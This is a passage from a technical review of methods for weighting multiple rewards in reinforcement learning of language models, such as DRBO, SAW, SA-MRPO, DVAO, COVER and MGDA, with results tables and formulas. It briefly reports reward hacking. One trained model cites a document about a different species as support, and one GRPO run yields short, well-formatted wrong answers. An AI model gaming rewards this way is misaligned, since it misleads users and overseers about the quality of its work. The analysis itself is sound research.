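Most of the improvement over the untrained model, which Chen and colleagues emphasise, came from reinforcement learning whatever the weights. On ASQA, Llama-3-8B gained 5.53 points with the inverse rule and 5.09 with equal weights. Each rule beat equal weights in three of the four comparisons, by at most 1.45 points. The other baseline, ALaRM, is less informative because it scored below the untrained model every time.

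A lead of 0.44 points is also too small to trust. Chen and colleagues report the inverse rule's results on Llama-3-8B and ASQA twice, with slightly different figures. The second set averages 48.63, just below the average for equal weights.

The scores on the weakest metric are a better test of DRBO's purpose. On ASQA, Llama-3-8B scored lowest on fluency, at 22.0. Equal weights raised this score to 25.0, and the inverse rule raised it to 27.9. The inverse rule's citation score was 2.5 points lower than with equal weights, which is the kind of trade the rule should make. On ELI5, the model scored lowest on correctness, at 18.8, and all three training methods lowered that score slightly. The overall score still rose because the citations improved.

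Longer training would not necessarily have helped. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on ASQA, fluency dropped at step 50, and they warn that long runs may overfit. The inverse rule would correct such a drop slowly, because the 50 earlier steps would still dominate the average.

In another test, they changed the preset importance of fluency, correctness and citations from 1:1:1 to 1:2:3.

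| Rule and preset importance | Fluency | Correctness | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse, 1:1:1 | 27.11 | 51.04 | 67.75 |
| Inverse, 1:2:3 | 25.62 | 49.84 | 68.34 |
| Delta, 1:1:1 | 24.13 | 50.54 | 68.37 |
| Delta, 1:2:3 | 33.13 | 50.93 | 69.54 |

With the delta rule, all three scores rose, and the average of 51.2 was the best of any ASQA run on this model. But the largest gain, 9 points, was in fluency, the metric whose relative importance had been cut. That gain is hard to explain by the preset weights, and with only one run, it could be due to chance. With the inverse rule, the results were closer to what one would expect from the change in weights. Citations improved by 0.6 points, and the other two scores fell by more than a point each.

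Chen and colleagues also checked a few sample outputs for reward hacking and concluded that the metrics reflected real performance, but one of their examples suggests otherwise. When asked for the botanical name of "lady finger", the untrained model named an orchid, *Caladenia catenata*, and cited all three retrieved documents. The trained model gave the same name in a longer answer that discussed each document separately. It described the third as further support, but that document is about a different species, *Caladenia prolata*.

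### Shopping tasks

The second experiment used Shopping MMLU, a benchmark based on data from Amazon. Its eight types of task include named entity recognition (finding phrases such as brand names in a query), retrieval, multiple choice, ranking and translation, and each type has its own metric. The overall score is again a plain average across the task types, so the 200 extraction questions count as much as the 13,815 multiple-choice ones.

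| Model | Untrained | Equal weights | Inverse | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.92 | 34.67 | 36.31 | 34.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.19 | 38.93 | 39.52 | 38.20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.27 | 45.88 | 51.58 | 48.29 |

The inverse rule beat equal weights on all three models, and Chen and colleagues' best evidence for it is its 5.7-point lead on Llama-3-8B. With equal weights, that model's multilingual text generation score rose from 38.8 to 53.1, but its named-entity score fell from 58.1 to 44.2. The inverse rule left the multilingual score almost unchanged and raised the named-entity score to 67.6. It beat equal weights on six of the eight metrics.

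That lead partly reflects how poorly the equal-weight run did, since it finished below the untrained model. The inverse rule gained 3.3 points over the untrained model. The equal-weight run may have had an unsuitable learning rate or just bad luck, and a second run would help to show which.

Chen and colleagues report a significance test with four random seeds and p-values below 0.002, but the test compares the inverse rule with the untrained model, not with equal weights. The seeds also seem to have been varied only in testing, because the trained Llama-3-8B had a multiple-choice accuracy of 76.49 with all four. Four separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce the same score.

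On Llama-3.2-1B, every method with equal preset importance scored below the untrained model. The lowest-scoring metric, extraction, fell from 13.5 to 8.2 with the inverse rule and to 3.7 with equal weights. Doubling the preset importance of named entities raised the overall score from 36.31 to 39.27, the only result for this model above the untrained score in the main comparison. This manual change added more (3.0 points) than replacing equal weights with the inverse rule had (1.6 points), so DRBO doesn't remove the need to choose weights by hand.

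These results also contradict Chen and colleagues' conclusion from the citation experiment that the inverse rule suits stronger models and the delta rule suits weaker ones. On the shopping tasks, the inverse rule did better on every model, including the smallest. The delta rule did worse than equal weights on both small models.

A smaller test compared DRBO with training on one task after another. Llama-3.2-1B trained on extraction, then retrieval, then named entities, and its final scores were 7.7, 18.1 and 42.9. Training on all eight tasks at once with the inverse rule gave 8.2, 20.3 and 33.2. DRBO's slightly higher scores on the first two tasks are consistent with Chen and colleagues' claim that it avoids damage to tasks learned earlier, but training in sequence had the higher average over the three.

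The paper's largest improvement was on the official test server of a 2024 competition, where the inverse rule raised Llama-3-8B's average on three metrics from 43.5 to 59.8. This test included no equal-weight run for comparison, and the server has since closed.

### What the single-metric runs add

Chen and colleagues also trained on one shopping metric at a time, setting the weights of the others to zero. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B only on named entities, its score on that task rose from 11.4 to 29.3. Most of its other scores fell, including retrieval, which dropped from 38.6 to 27.4. They write that multiple choice still benefited, but that score also fell, from 56.1 to 54.7.

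This run shows that the model could learn to recognise named entities much better than it did in the combined runs. It scored 12.2 with equal weights and 9.4 with the inverse rule, and the latter was lower than before training. Named entities were the model's second-weakest metric, so a method for raising weak metrics should have helped here. The single-metric run may have trained more on these questions, but that doesn't explain why the inverse rule did worse than equal weights.

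The single-metric runs on Llama-3.2-1B are even less favourable to DRBO:

| Llama-3.2-1B trained on | Average over all eight metrics |
|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 36.9 |
| Retrieval only | 37.7 |
| Generation only | 37.4 |
| Translation only | 36.8 |
| All eight, inverse rule | 36.3 |
| All eight, equal weights | 34.7 |

Training on any one of these three metrics gave a better average score across all eight than training on all eight with the inverse rule. Generation training also raised the translation score to 20.4, slightly higher than translation training did. For this model, leaving some rewards out might have worked better than balancing them, although the differences are small and come from single runs.

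### Tests by another group

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested both rules again with other models and training algorithms. In the table, the maths scores are average accuracy on three benchmarks. The scores for cited answers are the average of correctness and citation quality on ASQA and ELI5. The open-ended scores come from a reward model that grades helpfulness, correctness and coherence.

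| Task and model | Algorithm | Untrained | Equal weights | Inverse | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 55.9 | 37.5 | 43.5 | 51.2 |
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | GDPO | 55.9 | 52.5 | 43.0 | 51.4 |
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | PPO | 55.9 | 54.3 | 55.7 | 49.6 |
| Cited answers, Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 42.8 | 51.0 | 57.6 | 44.8 |
| Cited answers, Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO | 40.3 | 59.2 | 66.1 | 47.9 |
| Open-ended answers, Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 57.9 | 78.9 | 78.7 | 78.9 |

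The inverse rule did best on answers with citations, the task where Chen and colleagues had first tried it, and its lead was much larger than the one they found. For Llama-3.1-8B on ELI5, equal weights produced good citations but a correctness score of only 14.8. The inverse rule raised correctness to 49.7 and lowered the citation score by less than two points. This is the clearest case of DRBO raising a weak metric. On the same task, the delta rule scored 6.2 points below equal weights on one model and 11.3 points below on the other.

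On maths, the results depend on the training algorithm. The rewards were for accuracy, format and length, and under GRPO with equal weights the model learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. Both rules reduced this problem, but switching to GDPO with equal weights raised accuracy to 52.5, more than either rule achieved under GRPO. Adding the inverse rule to GDPO lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. No combination matched the untrained model's accuracy, although that model followed the required format only a quarter of the time.

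On open-ended answers the weights made almost no difference. The three scores tend to rise together, so there was little imbalance to correct.

Yuan and colleagues ran each setting once, and they tested DRBO as a baseline for their own method, which also accounts for how much each reward fluctuates. They left fluency out of the citation task because its metric, MAUVE, scores a whole set of texts at once and doesn't naturally score individual responses. This is also a weakness in the original experiment, because a fluency reward of this kind doesn't distinguish the fluent responses in a batch from the rest.

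### Limits that Chen and colleagues acknowledge

Chen and colleagues state two main limits of DRBO. Normalising rewards on very different scales well requires prior knowledge, and a large number of rewards is hard to balance. They also say that DRBO aims for balance and does not rigidly pursue the Pareto front. Another set of weights may therefore beat its more balanced result on every metric.

An appendix lists further difficulties, including conflicting metrics, reward distributions that shift during training, and rewards that the model rarely earns. Rare rewards directly affect the standardisation. If only one response in 100 earns a reward of 1, the standard deviation is about 0.1, and a single success scores about +10 after standardisation. If none of the 200 sampled responses earns the reward, the standard deviation is zero and the formula fails. A developer would need to set the scale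 by hand or, if the model can't yet earn the reward at all, start with easier problems.

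## Setting weights from reward statistics during training

DRBO averages each metric over the whole run, so its weights react slowly when a metric begins to fall. Four methods from 2026 use more recent scores. SAW, SA-MRPO and DVAO set the weights from the current batch alone, while COVER uses a moving average. All four need only the rewards already collected during training, but they use different statistics. The choice of statistic can change the share of the weight given to a rarely earned reward from 17% to 83%.

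### SAW: spread relative to the mean

A model learns some rewards faster than others. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAW* that once a model has nearly mastered a reward, the remaining differences between responses are mostly noise. GDPO normalises each reward separately, which amplifies that noise.

SAW, short for Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting, gives each reward a weight proportional to its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean:

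$$\mathrm{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_j \mathrm{CV}_j}$$

Here $\sigma_k$ and $\mu_k$ are the standard deviation and mean of reward $k$ over the whole batch. If a fraction $p$ of responses get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the coefficient is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. Suppose 95% of the maths assistant's responses follow the required format and 40% are correct. The coefficients are 0.23 for format and 1.22 for correctness, so correctness gets 84% of the weight.

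SAW multiplies the normalised advantages by these weights when used with GDPO, and the raw rewards, before adding them, when used with GRPO. In both versions, developers can also multiply in their own priority weights.

The coefficient only makes sense when the mean is positive, so SAW first subtracts the lowest possible reward from every score. This makes the weights depend on where the scale begins. If a quality score from 0 to 10 has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, its coefficient is 0.125. A developer who doesn't know the lowest possible score might subtract the lowest score in the batch instead. If that is 6, the mean becomes 2 and the coefficient becomes 0.5, four times as large for the same responses. He et al. list this sensitivity as a limitation of the method.

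### SA-MRPO: distance from the maximum

SA-MRPO, by Wang and colleagues, starts from GDPO's normalised advantages and shrinks each reward's weight as the reward approaches its ceiling:

$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^{\gamma}$$

Here $s_k$ is the reward's saturation in the current batch, and the exponent $\gamma$ controls how strongly saturation affects the weight. With $\gamma = 1$ and equal starting weights, the format reward gets a weight of 0.05 and correctness gets 0.60, which is 92% of the total. Correctness has 78% of the total with $\gamma = 0.5$, and the two weights are equal with $\gamma = 0$, as in ordinary GDPO.

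These weights can change whether training encourages or discourages a response. In the earlier group of 16 answers, one correct answer had a formatting error. Its advantages were +1 for correctness and −3.87 for format, so GDPO strongly discouraged it. If that group belonged to a batch with the pass rates above, SA-MRPO with $\gamma = 1$ would give it a combined advantage of 0.60 × 1 − 0.05 × 3.87, or about +0.41. A wrong answer in the right format would get −0.59.

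Wang and colleagues derive the exponent at which the sign changes. If reward 1 is the more saturated of the two and has the larger pull on the response,

$$\gamma^* = \frac{\ln\big(w_1|A_1| \,/\, w_2|A_2|\big)}{\ln\big((1-s_2)/(1-s_1)\big)}$$

For the answer with the formatting error, this is ln 3.87 / ln 12, or about 0.54. Any larger exponent makes training encourage the answer. This result covers only one answer, so the whole update doesn't necessarily change direction.

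The rule needs a known minimum and maximum, which a learned reward model may not have. It also counts improvement that the model can't achieve, so correctness keeps a factor of at least 0.5 if the assistant can never solve more than half its problems. The rule doesn't guarantee that a mastered reward stays high, but it does raise the reward's weight again if the reward drops. If format compliance fell from 95% to 80%, for example, its weight would rise from 0.05 to 0.20.

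### DVAO: spread within each group

DVAO stands for Dynamic Variance-adaptive Advantage Optimization, but the formula that Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) give in *DVAO* uses the standard deviation, not the variance:

$$\tilde w_k = \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sum_l w_l\,\sigma_l}$$

The other important difference is that $\sigma_k$ measures the spread within one group of responses to the same prompt, so each prompt gets its own weights. If every prompt had a pass rate of 40% for correctness and 95% for the other reward, the standard deviations would be 0.49 and 0.22, and correctness would get 69% of the weight.

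DVAO multiplies these weights by the normalised advantages, each of which already contains a division by $\sigma_k$. The two cancel:

$$A_i = \sum_k \tilde w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\sigma_k} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\big(r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)\big)}{\sum_l w_l\,\sigma_l}$$

The numerator on the right is the response's ordinary weighted sum minus the group's average. GRPO divides the same number by the standard deviation of the sum. DVAO therefore multiplies every GRPO advantage in a group by the same factor, which Jiang and colleagues prove is never above 1. For two rewards with equal weights and equal standard deviations, the factor is 1 when they are perfectly correlated, 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 0.5 when their correlation is −0.5.

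DVAO makes smaller updates on prompts where the rewards conflict, but it keeps the weighted sum's balance between the rewards. It also keeps GRPO's ties between responses that earn different rewards.

### The three rules on one case

Suppose the developer adds a third reward, a check that only 2% of responses pass. The table gives each rule's weights on the normalised advantages, assuming equal starting weights and equally hard prompts. The last row shows a rule that uses the variance itself, as DVAO's name suggests. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

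| Rule | Correctness, with two rewards | Format, with three | Correctness, with three | 2% check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAW (with GDPO) | 84% | 3% | 14% | 83% |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 1 | 92% | 3% | 37% | 60% |
| DVAO | 69% | 26% | 58% | 17% |
| True variance | 83% | 15% | 78% | 6% |

With two rewards, all the rules favour correctness. They weight the third reward differently because a low pass rate affects each statistic differently. The coefficient of variation has no upper limit as the mean approaches zero, and for the check it is already 7. The distance from the maximum can't exceed 1, so SA-MRPO gives the check little more weight than any other reward with most of its range left. The variance is small whenever nearly all responses get the same score. It is the same for a reward that 2% of responses earn as for one that 98% earn, so a variance rule gives equal weight to a skill the model has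 barely begun to learn and one it has mastered.

Even a large weight has no effect in a group where no response passes the check, which happens in about 72% of groups when there are 16 responses per prompt. In a typical remaining group, one response passes and gets an advantage of +3.87 on the check before weighting. Under SAW, the check pushes that response about 18 times as strongly as the correctness reward pushes an ordinary correct answer. Under SA-MRPO, the ratio is about 5. DARA, the method in *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026), instead addresses the groups without a pass by calibrating each reward according to how often it gives a nonzero comparison within the batch.

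SAW suits a hard objective whose successes are rare but trustworthy, such as writing a program that passes a thorough set of hidden tests. It is risky when a pass may be luck. If the true pass rate is 0.1%, a batch of 1,024 responses would contain no passes about 36% of the time, and the check would then get no weight. If exactly one response passed, the check would get 96% of the weight, and that response could determine much of the update. Under SA-MRPO, the check's share would stay near 61% in both cases.

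SA-MRPO is the better choice when the rewards have real ceilings that the model can reach. The low weight that DVAO or a true variance rule gives the rare check is useful when that check is minor or unreliable, but not when it concerns safety and the model has yet to learn it. DVAO has another advantage because it measures variation within groups. If the model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, correctness varies across the batch, but no group has both right and wrong answers to compare. DVAO would then give correctness no weight, whereas SAW and SA-MRPO would still give it some.

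The choice between GDPO and GRPO matters as much as the choice of statistic. In SAW's GRPO version, the raw reward's own spread also counts, so the weight on its normalised advantage is proportional to

$$\mathrm{CV}_k \times \sigma_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\mu_k} = \frac{p(1-p)}{p} = 1 - p$$

That is the same as SA-MRPO's weight with an exponent of 1, so for pass-or-fail rewards on equally hard prompts, SAW with GRPO gives the 2% check 60% of the weight rather than 83%.

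### Results for SAW

He and colleagues tested SAW on tool calling, with the same two rewards that Liu and colleagues used for GDPO, correctness and format. Correctness levelled off after about 25 to 30 steps, when the format reward was only beginning to rise. SAW moved weight to format, which helped the model learn the format noticeably sooner when training with GRPO. The table gives accuracy on version 4 of the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard.

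| Model and algorithm | Equal weights | SAW | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 32.55% | 33.53% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GDPO | 33.82% | 34.02% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 36.27% | 36.35% | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GDPO | 35.58% | 36.62% | 1.04 |

All four gains are positive, but the smallest equals only about three of the benchmark's 3,331 cases. The figures are averages over four evaluations, which reduces noise from testing but not from training. With GDPO on the smaller model, both rewards ended at similar levels with or without SAW, so SAW mainly sped up learning there.

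SAW's small effect on training time is easier to establish. SAW added less than 3% to the time per step, while a method from Lu and colleagues that computes a separate gradient for each reward added 159% to 189%. That method's overall accuracy was also lower than SAW's in all four comparisons, by 0.09 to 0.75 points.

The second task was summarising Reddit posts, with rewards for quality and conciseness. SAW raised the total score from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. Most of the improvement was in quality. Gemini 3 Flash graded the summaries in both training and the final test, so some of the gain could come from learning that grader's preferences. Neither experiment had more than two rewards, and SAW is still untested in a real run on a case like the 2% check.

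### Results for SA-MRPO

Wang and colleagues compared SA-MRPO with GDPO on five maths benchmarks in three settings: Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for correctness, length and format, and Qwen2.5-3B with and without the format reward. SA-MRPO was more accurate in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Its lead averaged about 1.4 points and was largest, at 5.0 points, on AIME with the 7B model. Each setting had one training run. SA-MRPO exceeded the 4,000-token budget more often than GDPO in 10 comparisons, but never in more than 1.7% of its responses.

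On code, with rewards for passing tests and for running without errors, the pass rate rose by 0.6 to 2.3 points on three benchmarks and fell on the fourth. Programs crashed or failed to compile more often on three of the four. This trade-off is expected, since the rule takes weight away from the easier reward, which here is running without errors.

Using a nonzero exponent matters more than its exact value. For the 3B model with two rewards, average accuracy was 26.4% with an exponent of 0, which is GDPO, and between 27.5% and 28.0% with exponents from 0.25 to 1. An exponent of 0.5 did best.

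In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues compared the three rules by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for correctness and brevity. The length reward was highest for responses of up to 1,024 tokens and zero beyond 2,048. Accuracy is the average over four maths benchmarks and two or three training runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.8% | 2,212 |
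| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| DVAO | 40.0% | 508 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

GDPO and DVAO shortened responses the most and lost accuracy. SAW and SA-MRPO optimized less for brevity once the length reward was high, which preserved accuracy but left responses longer. Much of their lead over GDPO therefore comes from trading brevity for accuracy. Most developers would probably prefer that trade-off here because responses of 487 tokens already earned nearly the full length reward.

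The comparison between SAW and SA-MRPO is easier to interpret because their responses were equally long. SA-MRPO's lead of 2.5 points is only slightly larger than the spread between training runs. On problems from the training collection, SA-MRPO scored 0.533 for correctness and SAW scored 0.510, each with a spread of less than 0.01. SA-MRPO benefited from an exponent chosen from several settings, whereas SAW has nothing to tune.

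### Results for DVAO

In their own experiments, Jiang and colleagues found much larger benefits from DVAO. For maths, they trained two Qwen3 base models to answer correctly within 4,000 tokens. For tool calling, they trained two Qwen2.5 models for correctness and format. The second figure in each cell is the share of responses that met the length limit or followed the format.

| Model and task | Weighted sum | GDPO | DVAO |
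|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 39.0% / 96.4% | 13.4% / 97.8% | 42.2% / 99.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 46.3% / 98.7% | 14.7% / 100.0% | 47.5% / 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, tools | 51.0% / 60.5% | 52.7% / 65.9% | 56.7% / 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tools | 58.4% / 76.4% | 60.1% / 68.1% | 63.0% / 79.2% |

DVAO beat the weighted sum on both measures every time, by 1.2 to 5.6 points in accuracy. It also did better across a range of fixed starting weights for the 4B maths model and the 3B tool-calling model. On maths, the 8B model trained for accuracy alone reached 52.6% accuracy, but 37% of its responses were too long.

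GDPO's maths results are hard to accept as a fair baseline. The untrained models scored 25.8% and 33.3%, and training with GDPO roughly halved their accuracy. A version that normalised each reward separately but skipped GDPO's batch step scored 38.8% and 45.4%. Liu and colleagues saw no such drop in their own GDPO runs, which suggests a problem with the runs that halved accuracy.

DVAO's lead over the weighted sum is more credible, but its cause is uncertain. DVAO changes only how much each prompt counts. The experiments used AdamW, which largely cancels a uniform change in update size, so the benefit would have to come from giving less weight to prompts on which the rewards conflict. Jiang and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

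Group size may explain why DVAO did so much worse in the side-by-side test. Wang and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt, while Jiang and colleagues sampled 16 and warn that the estimates may become noisy with four or fewer.

### COVER: raising a weight when its covariance is low

COVER, Lu and Jiang's controller, uses the covariance law, which states that a reward tends to rise when it varies together with the combined score. After each update, COVER does the following for every reward.

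1. Compute the covariance between the reward and the advantage within each prompt's responses, and average it over the batch. The advantage here includes GRPO's clipping, if training uses it.
2. Update a moving average $\bar c_k$, with a weight of 0.1 on the new value.
3. If the moving average is below a target $c_k^*$, raise the reward's weight:

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k \exp\!\big(\eta\,\max(0,\ c_k^* - \bar c_k)\big)$$

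With $\eta = 0.05$, a target of 0.40 and a moving average of 0.10, the weight grows by 1.5% in one step. When every reward meets its target, the weights stay constant and training continues with an ordinary weighted sum of the rewards. A weight never decreases, but its share of the total can shrink as others grow.

Lu and Jiang varied the target for accuracy when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on MATH-500, with three runs for each setting:

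| Accuracy target | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Conciseness | Length (tokens) | Accuracy's final share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (weighted sum) | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 | 33% |
| 0.15 | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 106 | 38% |
| 0.20 | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 | 46% |
| 0.30 | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 | 142 | 61% |
| 0.40 | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 | 74% |

The default target of 0.15 made no useful difference. The best setting cut the drop in accuracy by a third and lengthened responses by more than half. But with targets of 0.20 or higher, the covariance never reached the target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step. A schedule that simply increased that weight over time might have done as well, but there was no such control.

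The closest test of whether the timing of weight changes matters was on IFEval, where Lu and Jiang took the average weights from a COVER run and kept them fixed in a new one. The model trained with fixed weights followed instructions less well (0.676 against 0.714 with COVER) but scored higher on helpfulness (0.764 against 0.729). Timing may therefore matter, but the result is closer to a different trade-off than to a clear win for COVER.

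COVER did best on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where accuracy ended 0.04 below its peak instead of 0.20. When Lu and Jiang switched from REINFORCE++ to GRPO, COVER only matched the weighted sum on every model.

A reward can have low covariance because the model has already mastered it and all responses score alike, in which case it doesn't need more weight. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness was already at 0.999 before training, but COVER still raised its weight at every step, to about 71% of the total. SA-MRPO would have given it almost no weight. The mistake did no visible harm because a reward that hardly varies has little influence on a weighted sum. But the same weights would amplify every rare failure if they were applied to GDPO's normalised advantages.

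On programming tasks, where the pass rate declined gradually, COVER reduced the drop from 0.141 to 0.090, while conciseness fell from 0.864 to 0.720. COVER was too slow to stop the collapse of the XSum summaries. Coverage lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps, while COVER raised coverage's share of the weight only from 33% to 35%. That share eventually reached 68%, but coverage ended at 0.053, compared with 0.054 under the weighted sum.

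A higher target would speed up the response, but the best target varies between models. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.30 to 0.45. A target of 0.40, which worked best for the smaller model, gave an average accuracy of 0.16 at step 210, about half that of the weighted sum.

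## Setting weights from gradients or from the best trade-offs found so far

COVER relies on the covariance law, which ignores that all of a model's responses depend on the same parameters. A reward's *gradient* accounts for this. It points in the direction of parameter change that raises the reward's average fastest, and its length is the rate of that increase.

With $g_i$ for the gradient of reward $i$, a small step of size $\eta$ in a direction $d$ changes that reward by about

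$$\Delta J_i \approx \eta\, g_i \cdot d$$

The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. If $d$ is another reward's gradient, the formula gives the side effect of training on that reward. A positive dot product means improving one reward helps the other, and a negative one means it hurts. Scores can't show this, because a model that scores 0.5 for correctness and 0.9 for brevity could be in either situation.

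Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradients of its two rewards are (2, 0) and (0, 1). Their dot product is zero, so training on one reward does not change the other. With equal weights, the update is (1, 0.5). Per unit of step size, it raises the first reward by 2 and the second by 0.5.

### MGDA, the minimum-norm rule

The Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

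$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\lVert \sum_i \alpha_i\, g_i \Big\rVert^2 \quad \text{with } \alpha_i \ge 0,\ \ \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

*Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) applied the rule to neural networks that learn several tasks at once. For two gradients, the problem has an exact solution:

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{(g_2 - g_1)\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1 - g_2 \rVert^2}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. In the example, this is 1/5, so the first reward gets a weight of 0.2. The update is (0.4, 0.8), and both rewards rise by 0.8.

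The equal gains follow from a result Désidéri proved. If the shortest combination isn't zero, following it improves every objective, and all objectives with a weight above zero improve at the same rate. If it is zero, the model is at a *Pareto stationary* point, where no small step improves every objective at once.

That guarantee is limited because a Pareto stationary model need not be on the Pareto front, and a larger change might still improve every reward. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of optimisation methods, adds that even a Pareto-optimal result can be unacceptable on a critical task. The guarantee also assumes exact gradients and tiny steps. Lu and Jiang later found that interference also occurs with methods that combine gradients.

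Another weakness is that the smallest gradient controls the update. If the second gradient were (0, 0.1), the first reward's weight would drop to 0.0025, and both rewards would rise by only 0.01. If the second gradient were zero, MGDA would give the second reward all the weight and training would stop. This could happen if the model has mastered that reward or never earns it.

### The gradient rule of Lu and colleagues

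Lu and colleagues choose weights to raise the sum of all the rewards as fast as possible. With weights $w_i$, a small step changes that sum in proportion to

$$\sum_i w_i\, I_i, \qquad I_i = g_i \cdot \sum_k g_k$$

The influence $I_i$ is the squared length of the reward's own gradient plus its dot products with the other gradients. Maximising the sum outright would put all the weight on the most influential reward. Lu and colleagues therefore add a penalty for moving away from the previous weights, which leads to a gradual update:

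$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\, e^{\eta I_i}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{\eta I_j}}$$

In the example, the gradients add up to (2, 1), so the first reward has an influence of 4 and the second an influence of 1. Starting from equal weights with a step of 0.1, the first reward's new weight is

$$\frac{e^{0.4}}{e^{0.4} + e^{0.1}} \approx 0.57$$

| Rule | Weight on first reward | Update | Gain in first reward | Gain in second reward | Total gain |
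|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | (1.00, 0.50) | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| MGDA | 0.20 | (0.40, 0.80) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Lu and colleagues | 0.57 | (1.15, 0.43) | 2.30 | 0.43 | 2.72 |

The two rules move the weights in opposite directions. MGDA cuts the weight of any reward with a long gradient so that the slowest reward improves as fast as the others. The other rule gives more weight to rewards with long gradients because weight there adds most to the total.

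The difference matters more when the rewards conflict. If the second gradient were (−1, 1), equal weights would raise the first reward by 1 and leave the second unchanged. MGDA would give the first reward a weight of 0.4 and raise both by 0.4. Lu and colleagues' rule would give the first reward a weight of 0.55, raising it by 1.30 and lowering the second by 0.20.

Lu and colleagues interpret a long gradient as a sign that the model still has much to learn about that objective, which is only partly right. For a pass-or-fail reward that depends on a single parameter through a sigmoid, the gradient is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate. This is also the reward's variance, so weighting by gradient length, like weighting by variance, gives little weight to a skill the model has barely begun to learn. Noise also lengthens the measured gradient, so a reward that was pure noise would still get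 some weight, even though its true gradient would be zero.

If the gradients in the example stayed the same for ten steps, the first reward's weight would reach 0.95. To limit this growth, Lu and colleagues shrink the step size over time and prove that the ratio between any two weights then stays bounded. But the bound is very loose, and for those ten steps it would allow a ratio of about 9 million to 1.

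### PAMA: replacing gradients with advantages

A separate gradient for each reward is expensive when a model has billions of parameters. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, avoid the expense by applying the minimum-norm rule to advantages. Their method, PAMA, first sets negative advantages to zero. It then chooses weights $c_i$ to minimise

$$\Big(\sum_i c_i A_i\Big)^2$$

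Because the advantages are now single numbers of zero or more, the solution is the smallest advantage. A response with advantages of 0.8 and 0.3 trains the model with an advantage of 0.3, and a response with 0.8 and −0.2 has no effect. So PAMA works like the minimum rule for combining rewards, except that it never discourages bad responses.

PAMA's shortcut considers each response separately, so it loses the information gradients provide about how training on one response will change others. It can also run out of signal early. If some responses are better than expected only on the first reward and the rest only on the second, every response gets zero signal.

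The main burdens of MGDA are the extra backward passes that compute the gradients and the memory that holds them. With ten objectives and 10 billion parameters, the gradients would take up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per number. He and Maghsudi estimate that, at this size, MGDA needs about $10^{12}$ operations to find its weights and PAMA needs ten. This comparison exaggerates PAMA's benefit, because ordinary training uses $10^{12}$ operations on about 17 tokens, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

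In their smallest experiment, GPT-2 learned to write long, positive film reviews. PAMA reached a sentiment reward of 2.32 and a length reward of 1.42, compared with 1.62 and 1.23 for a weighted sum. The training curves average eight random seeds. The test on LLaMA-2 7B used one seed, and its results are less clear:

| Method | Harmlessness reward | Length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate MGDA | −0.28 | 9.08 |
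| Weighted sum | −0.13 | 5.35 |
| PAMA | 0.44 | 3.14 |

The goal was harmless responses that were as long as possible. PAMA's responses were the most harmless but also the shortest, at about 440 characters compared with 750 for the weighted sum. He and Maghsudi describe this as a favourable trade-off, but neither method did better on both harmlessness and length.

PAMA did badly when Lu and colleagues reimplemented it to train Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. With GRPO, it reached an accuracy of 0.360, and responses averaged 1,934 tokens, close to the limit of 2,048. The minimum may be the cause. If all the responses in a group are wrong, or all are clear, one reward has an advantage of zero for every response, and the group contributes nothing to training.

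### GAPO: rescaling the gradients first

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, keep the gradients but try to stop the smallest one from controlling the update. Their method, GAPO, divides each gradient by a power of its length before applying the minimum-norm rule:

$$\tilde g_i = \frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i \rVert^{p}}$$

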